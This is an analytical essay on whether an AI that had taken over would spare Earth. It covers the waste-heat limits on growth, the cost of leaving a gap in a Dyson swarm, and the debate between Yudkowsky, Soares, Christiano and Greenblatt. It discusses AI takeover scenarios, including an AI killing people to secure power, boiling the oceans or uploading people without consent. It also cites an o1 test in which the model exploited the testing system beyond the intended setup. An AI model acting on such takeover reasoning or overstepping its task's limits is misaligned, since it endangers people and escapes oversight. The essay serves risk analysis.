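Present conflicts over data centres give some idea of what AI computing requires, particularly cheap electricity, a grid connection and a way to get rid of heat. They are weak evidence about what would happen if AI systems held all the power, because humans are on both sides. The companies need permits, workers and customers, and the officials who grant the permits have to face voters. In terms of the earlier inequality, a company that ignored Tucson's residents would face a penalty (*p*), while an AI that controlled the courts, the police and the electricity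 supply would face none.

*AI 2027* includes a warning about this. In its race ending, people still formally approve the AI's expansion in 2030, when they can no longer refuse it. Tucson's residents are in a much stronger position, closer to that of the people of Williston, whose town the Garrison Dam's engineers protected, than to that of the people of Fort Berthold.

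## How much heat Earth can take

Tucson's residents objected to a data centre near them, but the heat from a much larger economy would affect people however far they lived from its machines. Computers, like other machines, turn almost all the energy they use into heat. The energy in a car's fuel, for example, ends up heating the engine, the brakes and the air the car pushes aside. More efficient machines do more with the same energy, but that energy still becomes heat.

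Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space. Its heat budget is how much extra heat it can shed before its surface becomes too hot for its occupants. This budget is much smaller for people than for machines.

### The radiative balance

Earth's temperature settles at the point where the planet emits as much power as it takes in:

absorbed sunlight + added heat = emitted radiation.

The emitted power is proportional to the fourth power of the temperature, measured in kelvin (K) from absolute zero. A rise of 1 K is the same as a rise of 1°C, and Earth's average surface temperature is about 288 K, or 15°C. If added heat raises the total power by a fraction *x*, the new temperature is

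*T*<sub>new</sub> = *T* × (1 + *x*)<sup>1/4</sup>, or roughly *T* × (1 + *x*/4) when *x* is small.

So 1 percent more power raises the temperature by about a quarter of 1 percent, assuming the atmosphere keeps letting out the same fraction of the surface's radiation.

Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts of sunlight, or 120,000 terawatts (TW), and humans use about 20 TW. Releasing an extra 1 percent of the absorbed power, or 1,200 TW, would warm the surface by about 0.7 K. Human power use would have to grow 60-fold, or double about six times, to reach 1,200 TW.

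Today's waste heat is too small to matter globally. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put it at about 0.04 watts per square metre of Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 for the greenhouse effect humans have added. After six doublings, waste heat would be about 2.4 watts per square metre, nearly as much as the added greenhouse effect.

Feedbacks would also raise the warming above 0.7 K. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which is a greenhouse gas, and melting ice uncovers darker ground and sea. *The Earth's Energy Budget, Climate Feedbacks, and Climate Sensitivity* (Forster, Storelvmo and colleagues, 2021), a chapter of the UN climate panel's main assessment, estimates that Earth sheds only about 1.16 more watts per square metre for each degree of warming once feedbacks have acted. Dividing 2.4 watts per square metre by that figure gives about 2 K of warming. The chapter's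 range for the feedbacks gives 1.3 K to almost 5 K.

### Larger amounts of heat

For larger additions of heat, the best guide is a climate model that includes clouds, ice and winds. *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere* (Haqq-Misra and Wolf, 2026) uses one to study how long plants will survive as the Sun slowly brightens. Its results also apply roughly to waste heat, because a planet must radiate away the heat produced on it as well as the starlight it absorbs. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026) makes the same point about planets heated from within by tides.

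The table compares the simple formula with estimates that include feedbacks. The 2 K in the first row follows from the work of Forster and colleagues. The other model results come from Haqq-Misra and Wolf and are for carbon dioxide at about its present level.

| Added heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Doublings of today's energy use | Warming by the simple formula | Warming with feedbacks |
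| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 6 | 0.7 K | about 2 K |
| 4.4% | 8 | 3 K | 8 K |
| 8.1% | 9 | 6 K | 12 K |
| 14.3% | just under 10 | 10 K | 22 K |
| 20% | just over 10 | 13 K | 60 K |

In the last row, the average surface temperature is about 75°C, and in the model no region remains suitable for complex life. Reaching it from the 12 K row takes slightly more than one doubling of energy use. The heat could therefore be severe but still survivable, at least in cold regions, when energy use was only one or two doublings from making the whole planet uninhabitable.

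The 100 trillion robots estimated in *The industrial explosion* might release this much heat. At 100 watts each, they would use about 10,000 TW, equal to about 8 percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs. If they ran on nuclear fusion, they would eventually warm the planet by about 12 K.

By the simple formula, the surface would reach 100°C after a little over 13 doublings of today's energy use, about seven and a half more than it takes to reach the 1 percent level. Naudé (2026) calculates in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* that reaching 100°C would take about 220,000 TW of waste heat. But runaway warming would probably begin well before then.

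This is because an atmosphere full of water vapour can emit only so much. As Goldblatt and Watson (2012), in *The Runaway Greenhouse*, explain, radiation escapes from such an atmosphere only near the top. Heating the surface evaporates more water and thickens the atmosphere from below, but the layer that emits to space stays at about the same temperature. Emission therefore levels off at around 300 watts per square metre, compared with about 240 today. If Earth had to shed more than that, its surface would keep warming until it reached about 1,400 K and glowed strongly enough for the radiation to get through the vapour. The oceans would evaporate on the way. (They would not boil all at once at 100°C, because the thickening atmosphere would raise the pressure and with it the boiling point.)

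Climate models differ on where this runaway would begin. Leconte, Forget and colleagues (2013) found in *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* that it would take about 10 percent more sunlight than today. They also found that dry air over the subtropics would let extra heat out, which earlier models had missed. In Haqq-Misra and Wolf's model, the climate is still stable, though extremely hot, with 20 percent more sunlight. The Sun would take roughly a billion years to brighten by the difference, but a growing economy would cover it in one doubling of its heat output.

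The planet would eventually settle at these temperatures, but the ocean would delay the warming, as it does now. Forster and colleagues estimate that the ocean has taken up 91 percent of the energy Earth has gained in recent decades. Warming its top 70 metres by 1 K takes about 10<sup>23</sup> joules. If no heat sank deeper, the 1 percent level would warm that layer by about 0.4 K in the first year, and the 20 percent level would warm it by more than 7 K. Mixing with deeper water would slow this, but warm water tends to stay on top, so the delay might be only years or decades.

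### Nuclear and solar power

How much a given amount of electricity heats Earth depends partly on its source. Nuclear fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atoms, so all of it is new heat. Fuel would not run out in time to prevent dangerous warming. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) estimates that the deuterium in seawater, a fuel for fusion, could supply 1.6 × 10<sup>31</sup> joules, enough to release Naudé's 220,000 TW for more than two million years.

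Solar panels mostly move heat from one place to another, because the ground would have absorbed much of the same sunlight and the electricity becomes heat somewhere else. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, call solar and wind power "thermodynamically safe" for this reason. But solar panels are darker than most deserts, so they absorb light that the ground would have reflected to space. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfectly black, perfectly efficient panels could add heat equal to about 30 percent of the power they collect.

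Real panels are less efficient, so they need to absorb more light for the same electricity. Suppose 1,000 watts of sunlight falls on desert that reflects 30 percent of it. The bare ground absorbs 700 watts. Panels that reflect only 5 percent absorb 950 watts and turn perhaps 200 of them into electricity. Earth therefore gains 250 watts of heat for 200 watts of electricity. A nuclear plant that turns a third of its heat into electricity would add 600 watts to produce the same amount. Solar power clearly adds less heat than nuclear power, but it still adds some when the panels cover bright ground.

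Clouds and air reflect most of the sunlight that Earth sends back to space, while the land and sea reflect only about 25 watts per square metre. Covering the entire surface with black solar panels could therefore add at most about that much heat, which might warm the planet by 15 K. By then, people would already have lost the sunlight they need to grow food. An economy that stayed on ground-based solar power would thus threaten people mainly by taking their land and light, while one that turned to fusion could overheat them without covering much land. Solar power beamed down from orbit could do the same, because it would add energy that Earth would not otherwise have received.

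### How soon growth could reach the limit

Balbi and Lingam ask how long a planet could remain habitable if a technological species kept using more energy. They consider three thresholds. Rapid warming of 6 K might cause biodiversity to collapse worldwide. Warming of 12 K could make large parts of Earth too hot for humans and most other mammals. At an average temperature of about 330 K (57°C), the planet could start losing its water to space. They find that if energy use grows by 1 percent a year, a planet like Earth becomes uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of when that growth began. For humanity, it began around 1800.

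Balbi and Lingam do not present this as a forecast, and nobody should take it as one. They also discuss species that stop growing or move their industry into space. The result is useful because it hardly depends on the details. If machines somehow released a tenth as much heat for the same work, they would reach the same temperature only 3.3 doublings later. By contrast, growing ten times as fast would cut the time to about a tenth. A robot economy that started at humanity's current energy use and doubled its energy use every year would pass Balbi and Lingam's first threshold in about eight years, allowing for feedbacks.

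Nachtrieb and Smith report that AI's electricity use has grown by about 15 percent a year over the last five years. They calculate that if energy use grew at this rate, Earth's surface would reach 100°C in 67 years. They call this the Kelvin limit.

Their calculation assumes that all human energy use is already growing at AI's rate. But they put AI at only 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2024, and total energy use has grown by only about 2 percent a year since 1964. If the 15 percent growth started instead from the 485 terawatt-hours that data centres used in 2025, reaching 100°C would take about 100 years. A smaller error makes their estimate slightly too long. They appear to start from about 255 K, which would be Earth's temperature without a greenhouse effect, and starting from the actual 288 K gives 62 years.

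The blog post *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) points out that 67 years is an upper bound on how long people could survive such growth, since Earth would become uninhabitable long before its surface reached 100°C. Based on the model results above, and ignoring the delay caused by the ocean, Earth would warm by 12 K in about 41 years if all energy use grew by 15 percent a year, or in about 80 years if only data centres' use did.

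The assumption that growth would continue unbroken is harder to defend. It is based on five years of data, and 67 years of growth at this rate would multiply energy use about 22,000 times. Nachtrieb and Smith acknowledge that rising electricity prices, more efficient hardware and a shortage of human-written text for training could all slow AI down. They also simulate the energy supply until fusion fuel runs out in about 2200, but no economy on Earth could follow that path, because by their own calculation the heat would have made the planet uninhabitable a century earlier.

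Their result is therefore a poor prediction for today's data centres, which need paying customers and power grids that others own. An AI economy that built its own power plants would avoid some of these limits. Naudé considers growth of 35 percent a year after superintelligence arrives and calculates that reaching 100°C would take 26 to 30 years, depending on how closely energy use follows economic output. That growth rate is also an assumption, but it is slower than doubling every year. How soon the heat became dangerous would depend mostly on how quickly machines could build more machines, and on whether whoever controlled them chose to stop.

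### Why a boundary does not keep heat out

Reservations lost land when settlers, miners or engineers took particular pieces of it. People in an enclave could at least see the boundary and object when someone crossed it. Waste heat would harm them even if nobody crossed it, because winds and ocean currents would spread the heat around the planet, and the enclave could become too hot to live in.

The mercury that illegal miners released into the Yanomami's rivers is a precedent for this kind of harm. Because a river carries pollution only downstream, people may be able to move upstream or find another source of water, but they cannot leave the atmosphere.

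An AI could harm an enclave just by releasing too much heat, without surveying it, evicting anyone or even knowing that it existed, so the expense (*c* in the earlier inequality) would be close to zero. The people living there could rely only on the penalty (*p*), or on the AI caring whether they survived.

A promise to respect the enclave's land would therefore not be enough to protect it. People would also need a limit on the heat released everywhere on Earth. To keep the eventual warming from waste heat to about 2 K, for example, all the machines on the planet could release no more than about 1,200 TW of new heat. The enclave could enforce this limit only if it had power over machines thousands of miles away.

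Some places would remain bearable longer than others. In Haqq-Misra and Wolf's simulations, the area suitable for complex life grows until sunlight is 14 percent stronger than today, because the polar regions thaw. This partly supports Lifland's idea that a misaligned AI could move people to Antarctica. But at 20 percent, even the poles are too hot. Human bodies cannot shed heat once the wet-bulb temperature (a measure that combines heat and humidity) reaches about 35°C, but people could shelter in refrigerated buildings. They would need power and spare parts for as long as the heat lasted, probably from the AI that had caused it.

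An AI could also cool Earth by blocking some sunlight. Goldblatt and Watson think reflective particles in the upper atmosphere would not last long enough to solve a problem like this, and that sunshades in space might need too much maintenance. An advanced AI could probably maintain them, but to offset heat equal to 20 percent of absorbed sunlight, it would have to block a fifth of the light that plants use. If it blocked all the light, its machines could release 120,000 TW without warming the surface beyond its present average, but nothing would grow outdoors.

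### Moving heavy computing into space

The same limit gives an AI a reason to put most of its computers off Earth. Zhu and Zhu describe computing in space as a "thermal quarantine zone" for Earth. Nachtrieb and Smith also see solar collection in space as the next step if AI's growth continues. Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin, which stands to gain from such a move, but their reasoning about heat does not depend on the company's interest.

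Computers are hard to cool in space because there is no air or water to carry the heat away. A flat radiator at 300 K sheds about 900 watts per square metre from its two sides, so a data centre using one gigawatt would need about 1.1 square kilometres of radiator. Zhu and Zhu give a similar figure of several square kilometres for gigawatts of heat. They also warn that rocket launches release heat, and that a data centre in orbit has to run long enough to make up for this. That should take about three months for a satellite that uses 50 watts per kilogram, because today's rockets burn fuel containing roughly 100 kilowatt-hours of energy for each kilogram they lift to low orbit.

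An AI economy would therefore have good reason to leave Earth eventually in order to keep growing. The effect on people would depend on how hot Earth became before then. A few extra doublings before it left could exhaust the human heat budget, but leaving earlier would slow its growth somewhat.

If the AI considered only its own machines, it might have little reason to leave Earth in time to keep the planet habitable for people. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, known as the Landauer limit, is proportional to absolute temperature, so 12 K of warming would raise it by only about 4 percent. Today's computers use far more energy than this minimum, and cooling them would take more energy on a hotter Earth, but engineers can build machines to run in heat that would kill a person. Such an AI could move most of its computing into space and still leave Earth too hot for people.

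## What sparing Earth would cost a superintelligence

An expanding AI economy might first have to slow its growth on Earth so that the planet stayed cool and people kept some land. If it then moved into space to keep growing, it would run mostly on sunlight, which nearly everything alive on Earth also depends on. Once its collectors surrounded the Sun, the AI would have to let some light past them for people to survive. The opportunity cost of sparing Earth is whatever the AI would give up by doing these things.

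### Earth's share of the Sun's light

By the time sunlight has travelled as far as Earth, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4π*d*<sup>2</sup>, where *d* is Earth's distance from the Sun. Earth catches the light that falls on a disc of area π*R*<sup>2</sup>, where *R* is Earth's radius. Its share is therefore

π*R*<sup>2</sup> / 4π*d*<sup>2</sup> = *R*<sup>2</sup> / 4*d*<sup>2</sup>.

Earth has a radius of 6,370 kilometres and is 149.6 million kilometres from the Sun, so it intercepts 4.5 × 10<sup>-10</sup> of the Sun's light, or about one part in 2.2 billion. Yudkowsky uses the same figure in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (the copy on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's website). He adds that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough to power everyone's body. That is about five millionths of the sunlight that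 reaches Earth, although growing food takes far more energy than the food contains.

### Building a Dyson swarm from Mercury

A Dyson swarm is a very large number of solar collectors that orbit the Sun and capture most of its output. The physicist Freeman Dyson popularised the idea in 1960. Because the collectors orbit separately, they don't need the strength that a solid shell around the Sun would.

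Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, describe how to build a swarm of collectors by taking Mercury apart. The collectors would orbit at about Mercury's distance from the Sun, 58 million kilometres. Half of Mercury's mass would be enough to cover a whole sphere of that radius with iron half a millimetre thick, and the reflecting film could be much thinner.

The work would begin with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight collected becomes useful energy on Mercury and that a tenth of this energy goes into throwing material into space. Half of the material is usable, and turning it into collectors in the right orbits takes five years. The new collectors beam energy back to Mercury, which speeds up the digging. On these assumptions, one square kilometre of panels could lift enough material in five years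 for more than 600 square kilometres of collectors. About six rounds at that rate would cover the sphere.

Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the material leaving in the last four years. For most of that time the swarm would be too small to dim the Sun noticeably. If the AI left no gap for Earth, people would then lose nearly all their sunlight within a few years.

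The schedule may be too fast, because taking a planet apart produces heat. Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10<sup>30</sup> joules. Doing most of that in four years requires an average of roughly 10<sup>22</sup> watts. If an equal amount became waste heat on the planet, each square metre of its surface would have to give off about twice as much power as a square metre of the Sun's. The AI could do some of the processing elsewhere, and the departing material would carry some heat away. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that cooling the core could be a problem. But a slower schedule would only postpone the loss of sunlight on Earth.

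### The cost of leaving a gap

To leave Earth's sunlight untouched, the swarm's collectors would have to stay out of every straight line between the Sun's disc and Earth. The Sun is about 109 times as wide as Earth, and light from every part of its disc reaches us, so these lines fill a long region that narrows from the Sun's width to Earth's. The swarm would therefore have to leave open more than 4.5 × 10<sup>-10</sup> of its sphere, the fraction that would be enough if the Sun were a point.

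Mercury's distance is about 39 percent of the way from the Sun to Earth. The region's radius there is

0.61 × 696,000 km + 0.39 × 6,370 km ≈ 429,000 km.

A round gap of this size takes up about 1.4 × 10<sup>-5</sup> of the swarm's sphere, roughly 30,000 times Earth's share of the light.

The gap would also have to move, because Earth takes 365 days to go around the Sun while a collector at Mercury's distance takes 88. Collectors could turn edge-on to the Sun as they passed through the gap. One orbiting in the same plane as Earth would have to do so for about six and a half hours every 116 days. A simpler design would leave an empty band all the way around the sphere, so that no collector ever came between Earth and the Sun. The band would take up about 0.7 percent of the sphere.

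| What the AI leaves uncollected | Share of the Sun's output |
| --- | --- |
| Only the light that reaches Earth | 4.5 × 10<sup>-10</sup> |
| A moving gap at Mercury's distance | 1.4 × 10<sup>-5</sup> |
| A permanently empty band at Mercury's distance | 0.7% |

Scaled to Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune, the cost rises from $77 to $2.3 million for the moving gap, or to about $1.3 billion for the empty band.

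But most of the light that came through either opening would miss Earth. The AI could catch it with more collectors farther out, which would bring the loss back close to the figure in the first row. Yudkowsky's figure is therefore a minimum that an AI could approach with a careful design. A careless design could lose millions of times more light. The AI would also have to keep the gap clear for as long as people needed the light.

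### The swarm's own heat

A gap in the swarm might not be enough to keep Earth habitable, because the swarm would also have to get rid of its waste heat. If it radiated this heat evenly in all directions, Earth would receive infrared radiation about as strong as sunlight is now, in addition to the sunlight coming through the gap.

If Earth absorbed the same fraction of the swarm's infrared as it does of sunlight, it would have to shed about 480 watts per square metre. It sheds about 240 today, and runaway warming would begin at around 300. Even if a third of the swarm's energy went to machines far from the Sun, Earth would have to shed about 400. The upper atmosphere might absorb some of the infrared before it warmed the surface, but that seems unlikely to close the gap.

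Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, expects life on Earth to freeze if an AI encloses the Sun. A swarm of solar collectors with no gaps would leave Earth dark and kill its plants, but whether the planet froze would depend on where the swarm sent its heat.

An AI could steer the heat away from Earth by using flat radiators and keeping their edges turned towards the planet, because a flat radiator gives off almost no heat from its edge. To limit the eventual warming to about 2 K, the swarm would have to divert about 99 percent of the heat that would otherwise reach Earth. This would not use up any sunlight, but it would restrict how the AI could arrange its radiators and might require more of them.

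Another option is to build the swarm outside Earth's orbit, where it would not block our sunlight and the panels would run cooler. Peters (2025) calculates the effect on Earth in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*. According to Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable*, a complete swarm would warm the planet by 140 K because Earth would be inside it and receive heat from all sides.

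Peters also describes a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun. It would warm Earth by less than 3 K and turn 4 percent of the Sun's output into electricity. According to pv magazine, its panels would cover 22 percent of the sphere. Peters considered the supply of silicon as well as the temperature, so 22 percent is not necessarily the most Earth could tolerate. But an AI that used this design and had no other way to cool Earth might have to give up most of the Sun's light to keep people alive.

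### Why lost time is costly

An AI that wanted as many resources as possible would care more about other galaxies than about the Sun. The expansion of space is accelerating, so sufficiently distant galaxies are receding too fast for anything that leaves here today to ever reach them. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the farthest reachable distance at about 16.5 billion light years. About 20 billion galaxies lie within that distance, and about three of them become permanently unreachable each year.

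Three galaxies are about one part in five billion of what remains. Waiting a million years would put about 0.02 percent of the reachable galaxies out of reach, and waiting a billion years would put about 20 percent out of reach. These proportions are nearly the same for slower spacecraft, although slower craft can reach fewer galaxies in total. They depend on the universe's expansion continuing to accelerate, as the standard cosmological model predicts. Ord notes that some evidence casts doubt on that model.

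Philosophers first studied this kind of opportunity cost as it applies to humans. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that every second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies could mean about 10<sup>29</sup> fewer human lives, if advanced computers could run simulated minds. He still concluded that safety mattered much more than speed, because reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

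The same reasoning applies to an AI with very different goals, provided it wants ever more matter and energy and doesn't mind waiting for them. It would lose only as much from a year's delay as from a one-in-five-billion chance of failure, so it could easily accept the delay but would care a great deal about whether the people it spared could ever threaten it.

Soares thinks humans could endanger a superintelligence, because people who had built one might build another. He argues that killing them would be easier than watching them forever. In a comment on his post, Christiano replies that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make the danger from humans tiny using much less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter suggests that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to each person without using much energy compared with what the person's body uses. Guards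 would add to the resources needed to spare people, but probably not by much once the AI was far more capable than they were.

For an AI with plans on this scale, sunlight matters little compared with time. Ord points out that losing three galaxies a year means losing thousands of stars every second. The AI would therefore lose about as much by giving people the entire Sun forever as it would from a delay of less than a thousandth of a second.

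The Sun would be worth more than that early on, while the AI needed its energy to launch spacecraft. But Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that a complete swarm could launch small probes towards every galaxy within their range in at most about six hours. Leaving a moving gap for Earth would lengthen a six-hour launch by about a third of a second, and leaving an empty band would add less than three minutes. The AI would lose much more if sparing Earth slowed industrial growth before the swarm existed.

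### How long the delay might be

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that keeping people physically alive would probably slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

In a 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano similarly estimates a delay "more like a month than a year". He expects pollution and heat from rapid industrial growth to threaten people well before a Dyson swarm does. He also thinks the delay might be only hours or days if AI advanced as suddenly as Soares and Yudkowsky expect. He notes that a trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year; a billionth would be about $100,000, shared among everyone on Earth.

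These are informed guesses, and Greenblatt calls his notes low-effort. The two estimates rest on much the same reasoning, so their agreement is not strong evidence that either is right. But they don't need to be very accurate. At Ord's rate, an AI that waited a month would lose about one part in 60 billion of the reachable galaxies, and it would have to wait about five years to lose a billionth.

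Suppose an AI economy doubles every year on Earth but takes two years to double in space, where it has to build everything from scratch. To keep Earth cool, it moves its growth into space four doublings earlier than it otherwise would. Those four doublings take eight years instead of four, so sparing Earth delays its expansion by four years. That delay is much longer than Greenblatt or Christiano expects, but the AI still loses less than a billionth of the galaxies it could have reached. If its factories grew as fast in space as on Earth, it would lose almost nothing by moving early.

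The estimate of a month is fragile because it depends on how easily industry could move off the planet. The estimate of less than a billionth is more reliable, at least for a patient AI that expects to reach other galaxies.

### Uploads, shelters or an intact Earth

An AI willing to give up some resources for human survival might still not preserve Earth. Redwood Research describes two ways to keep people in existence that would use fewer resources. The AI could upload people, which means scanning their brains and running copies on a computer, or it could move them into shelters.

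| What the AI preserves | What could still happen to Earth | Greenblatt's estimate of the cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People as uploads | The AI could use all of it | About a trillionth of long-run resources, perhaps less |
| People in shelters | The oceans could boil and the biosphere could be destroyed | More than uploads, less than an intact Earth |
| People on an intact Earth | No catastrophic environmental damage | Probably less than a billionth |

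Storing uploads would take very little material. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that 100 terabytes could record the connections in a human brain, and that a gram of diamond could in theory hold about 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> bits. At that density, records of all eight billion people would fit in about 130 grams. Running them as conscious minds would take computers and energy, but the computers would use only a small fraction of a star's output.

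Scanning people would be harder. Delaying expansion by less than two days would lose the AI a trillionth of the reachable galaxies, and that is not much time to scan eight billion brains. Greenblatt's figure is reasonable only if the AI could scan people extremely quickly or without delaying its expansion. People also disagree about whether an upload is the same person. Greenblatt counts uploading as death if the person did not consent and would not accept it on reflection.

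Shelters would keep people's bodies alive, but the AI would have to build them before the planet became uninhabitable. Suppose each person needed 10 tonnes of shelter and 10 kilowatts for air, cooling and food grown under lamps. Eight billion people would then need 80 billion tonnes of material and 80 TW of power. That is about four times the power humanity uses now, but only 0.05% of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

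Humanity extracts roughly 100 billion tonnes of raw materials a year, so an AI economy no larger than ours would need nearly ten months to produce the material for the shelters. An economy 64 times larger could produce it in less than five days. But if its energy use had grown in proportion and came mostly from nuclear power, its waste heat would by then be enough to warm Earth by about 2 K. If its economy doubled every year, the AI would thus have only a few years in which the shelters took little of its output and Earth was still livable.

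Keeping Earth intact would require much more restraint. The AI would have to limit the total heat from its machines, leave enough land for people and other species, and later leave a gap in the swarm and steer the swarm's heat away. People would then get air, water and crops without relying on the AI's machinery, which they would need in a shelter.

An AI with only a weak wish for people to survive might well choose one of the options that use fewer resources. Greenblatt thinks an AI with a very small motivation might still boil the oceans while keeping people in a shelter.

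### When the same delay is expensive

A month's delay is a small loss only for an AI that values distant galaxies in the far future about as much as resources it can have now. Economists describe impatience with a discount rate, the percentage of its value that something loses for each year of waiting. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a month's delay would reduce the value of everything the AI hoped to gain by about 0.4 percent. That is more than 200 million times the loss for a perfectly patient AI.

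Much weaker impatience would also matter. Greenblatt says a small wish to keep people alive might not be enough if the AI lost much more than one part in a million from a month's delay. A discount rate of only about 0.001 percent a year would bring the loss to one part in a million. However, he thinks impatient AIs would be less likely to take over, because they would gain less from a slow takeover and be more willing to accept a deal with humans.

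Competition could have much the same effect as impatience, because an AI that paused for a month might lose much of its resources to rivals that did not.

An AI whose ambitions were limited to Earth would also give up a lot by sparing it. Christiano gives the example of an AI that wants to turn this planet in particular into a giant data centre. Other galaxies could not replace the land and cooling it gave up here. Farming alone uses more than 40 percent of the habitable land, so such an AI would lose a large share of everything it wanted if it left people their present farms.

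Even an AI that expected to leave Earth would have few resources beyond it in the first years, when sparing people could take up a large part of the land, materials or power available to it. If it was confident of reaching other galaxies, it could accept this as a short delay. But if it thought it might never get that far, perhaps because spaceflight proved harder than expected, it would have to give more weight to what it was losing on Earth.

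## Whether an AI would pay a small price

A patient AI that expected to reach other galaxies would probably lose less than a billionth of its resources by sparing Earth. People who accept that figure still disagree about whether an AI would spare Earth, because they make different assumptions about its motives.

### An AI with no concern for people

Yudkowsky's remark about Bernard Arnault and the $77 was a reply to effective accelerationists, who advocate faster AI development and expect the size of the solar system to keep Earth safe. At the end of the version that MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) published, Yudkowsky writes that he expects powerful minds in general not to give up even a tiny part of their wealth for a goal that doesn't interest them. He means Arnault as an example of this and is not commenting on Arnault's generosity.

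Rich people spend small sums on all sorts of things, but Yudkowsky argues that a very rich AI would probably not happen to spend one on us. If Arnault spent $77 at a time on random things, he would run out of money before making three billion purchases. There are far more than three billion ways to spend $77, so he would probably never get to any particular one.

Let *f* be the fraction of its resources that an AI gives up by sparing Earth, and *m* the largest fraction it would give up to do so. The AI spares Earth if *m* > *f*. A bigger solar system makes *f* smaller but never zero, so size alone cannot protect people from an AI whose *m* is zero. Yudkowsky's comparison doesn't show that *m* is zero, and he treats whether it is as a separate question.

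Arnault would be a poor guide to *m* in any case. Giving $77 to everyone on Earth would cost more than $600 billion, so he has to refuse nearly all strangers even if he is fond of them. An AI could spare all of humanity for the equivalent of a single $77 payment. But if it also cared slightly about many other things, it might have to forgo most of them, just as Arnault has to refuse most strangers.

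An AI might also be easygoing and never want all the sunlight. Yudkowsky thinks that if such an AI escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company that made it would count it as a failure and build another. He also cites a security test in which OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden text. The software had failed to start, so the model found a flaw in the testing system, started the software itself and made it print the text. Yudkowsky takes this as a sign that training an AI to solve hard problems also makes it persistent.

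The o1 example shows persistence at a task someone had set, which is quite different from wanting every star. The point about companies is more convincing, because it holds if even one developer prefers an ambitious AI to an easygoing one. It also applies to a proposal by the economist Noah Smith, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Noah Smith on AI existential risk* (2025), to let a fairly smart AI change its own goals until it becomes "a harmless stoner". Nobody would pay much for such an AI, and its makers would probably replace it.

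Smith also proposes developing space sooner, so that humans and AI systems compete less for the same resources. This would lower *f*. It could save people from an AI that cared about them slightly, but an AI that didn't care at all would use Earth as well as space.

An AI with no concern for people might still have a selfish reason to preserve life on Earth for now. *Epistle to the Successor*, an open letter to a future AI, argues that the AI will know much more later and that restoring a destroyed ecosystem could take more resources than preserving it. This is a reasonable argument for keeping information about life on Earth but a weaker one for keeping eight billion people alive, since an AI could store genetic samples and brain scans and use the planet for something else.

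### The case for slight concern

In his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano thinks three reasons for an AI to kill people are more likely than complete indifference. AI systems might fight each other and take resources from humans to win, a fairly weak AI might kill people to secure its takeover, or an AI might want something that conflicts with human survival.

Christiano bases his case for slight concern on human societies, which will devote far more than a trillionth of their resources to all kinds of goals, including preserving the environment and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to be similarly messy, and he sees many ways it could come to care a little about the civilisation that created it. He thinks the probability that it would care could plausibly be as low as 50 percent, but not as low as 10 percent.

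Humans are also our only example of minds this capable, and they show some regard for creatures that can do nothing for them. Christiano would find it strange to be confident that AI systems will have a million times less regard than that. One example is not much evidence, but it is hard to dismiss, especially when companies train AI systems on human writing. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that this training might leave an AI about as concerned for humans as people would be for an existing civilisation of intelligent octopuses.

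Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even a little about people, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. In his reply to Christiano, though, he concedes that an AI is moderately likely to care slightly about something resembling humans. But the AI might then build an improved version of that thing instead of looking after the people who already exist. Similarly, humans who set out to preserve nature might decide to end the suffering of wild animals, and could end up preserving something very different from nature as it is now.

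Yudkowsky and Soares develop this objection in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suppose that an AI has picked up a preference for "free people getting what they want" and will devote a millionth or a billionth of the universe to it. The AI might grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for humanity to be destroyed. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, when serious training began. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals. They present these as illustrations, not predictions, because they doubt an AI would end up with even this preference.

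Christiano replies that someone trying to help a weaker creature will normally try something else if they see that it hates the help. This seems right if the AI cares about what existing people want, but it doesn't help if the AI cares about some ideal of a human that they fail to match.

The examples also show two kinds of failure. A humanity stuck with the values of the 2020s would be worse off than it could have been, but alive. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore give stronger reasons to doubt that an AI's slight concern for humans would lead to a good future than to doubt that it would let humans survive.

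### When a slight concern buys very little

Even an AI that cared about existing people, in a way they would recognise, might not give up a billionth of its resources for them. Caring slightly about something can mean setting aside a small share of one's resources for it, or it can mean giving it a small, fixed value and comparing that with the value of every other use of those resources.

A commenter on Redwood Research's notes imagines an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 point and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. If it killed everyone, it would lose 8 billion points, as many as it would gain from 8 million stars. The commenter thinks such an AI would slow its expansion to avoid killing people but would not give them a star of their own to develop.

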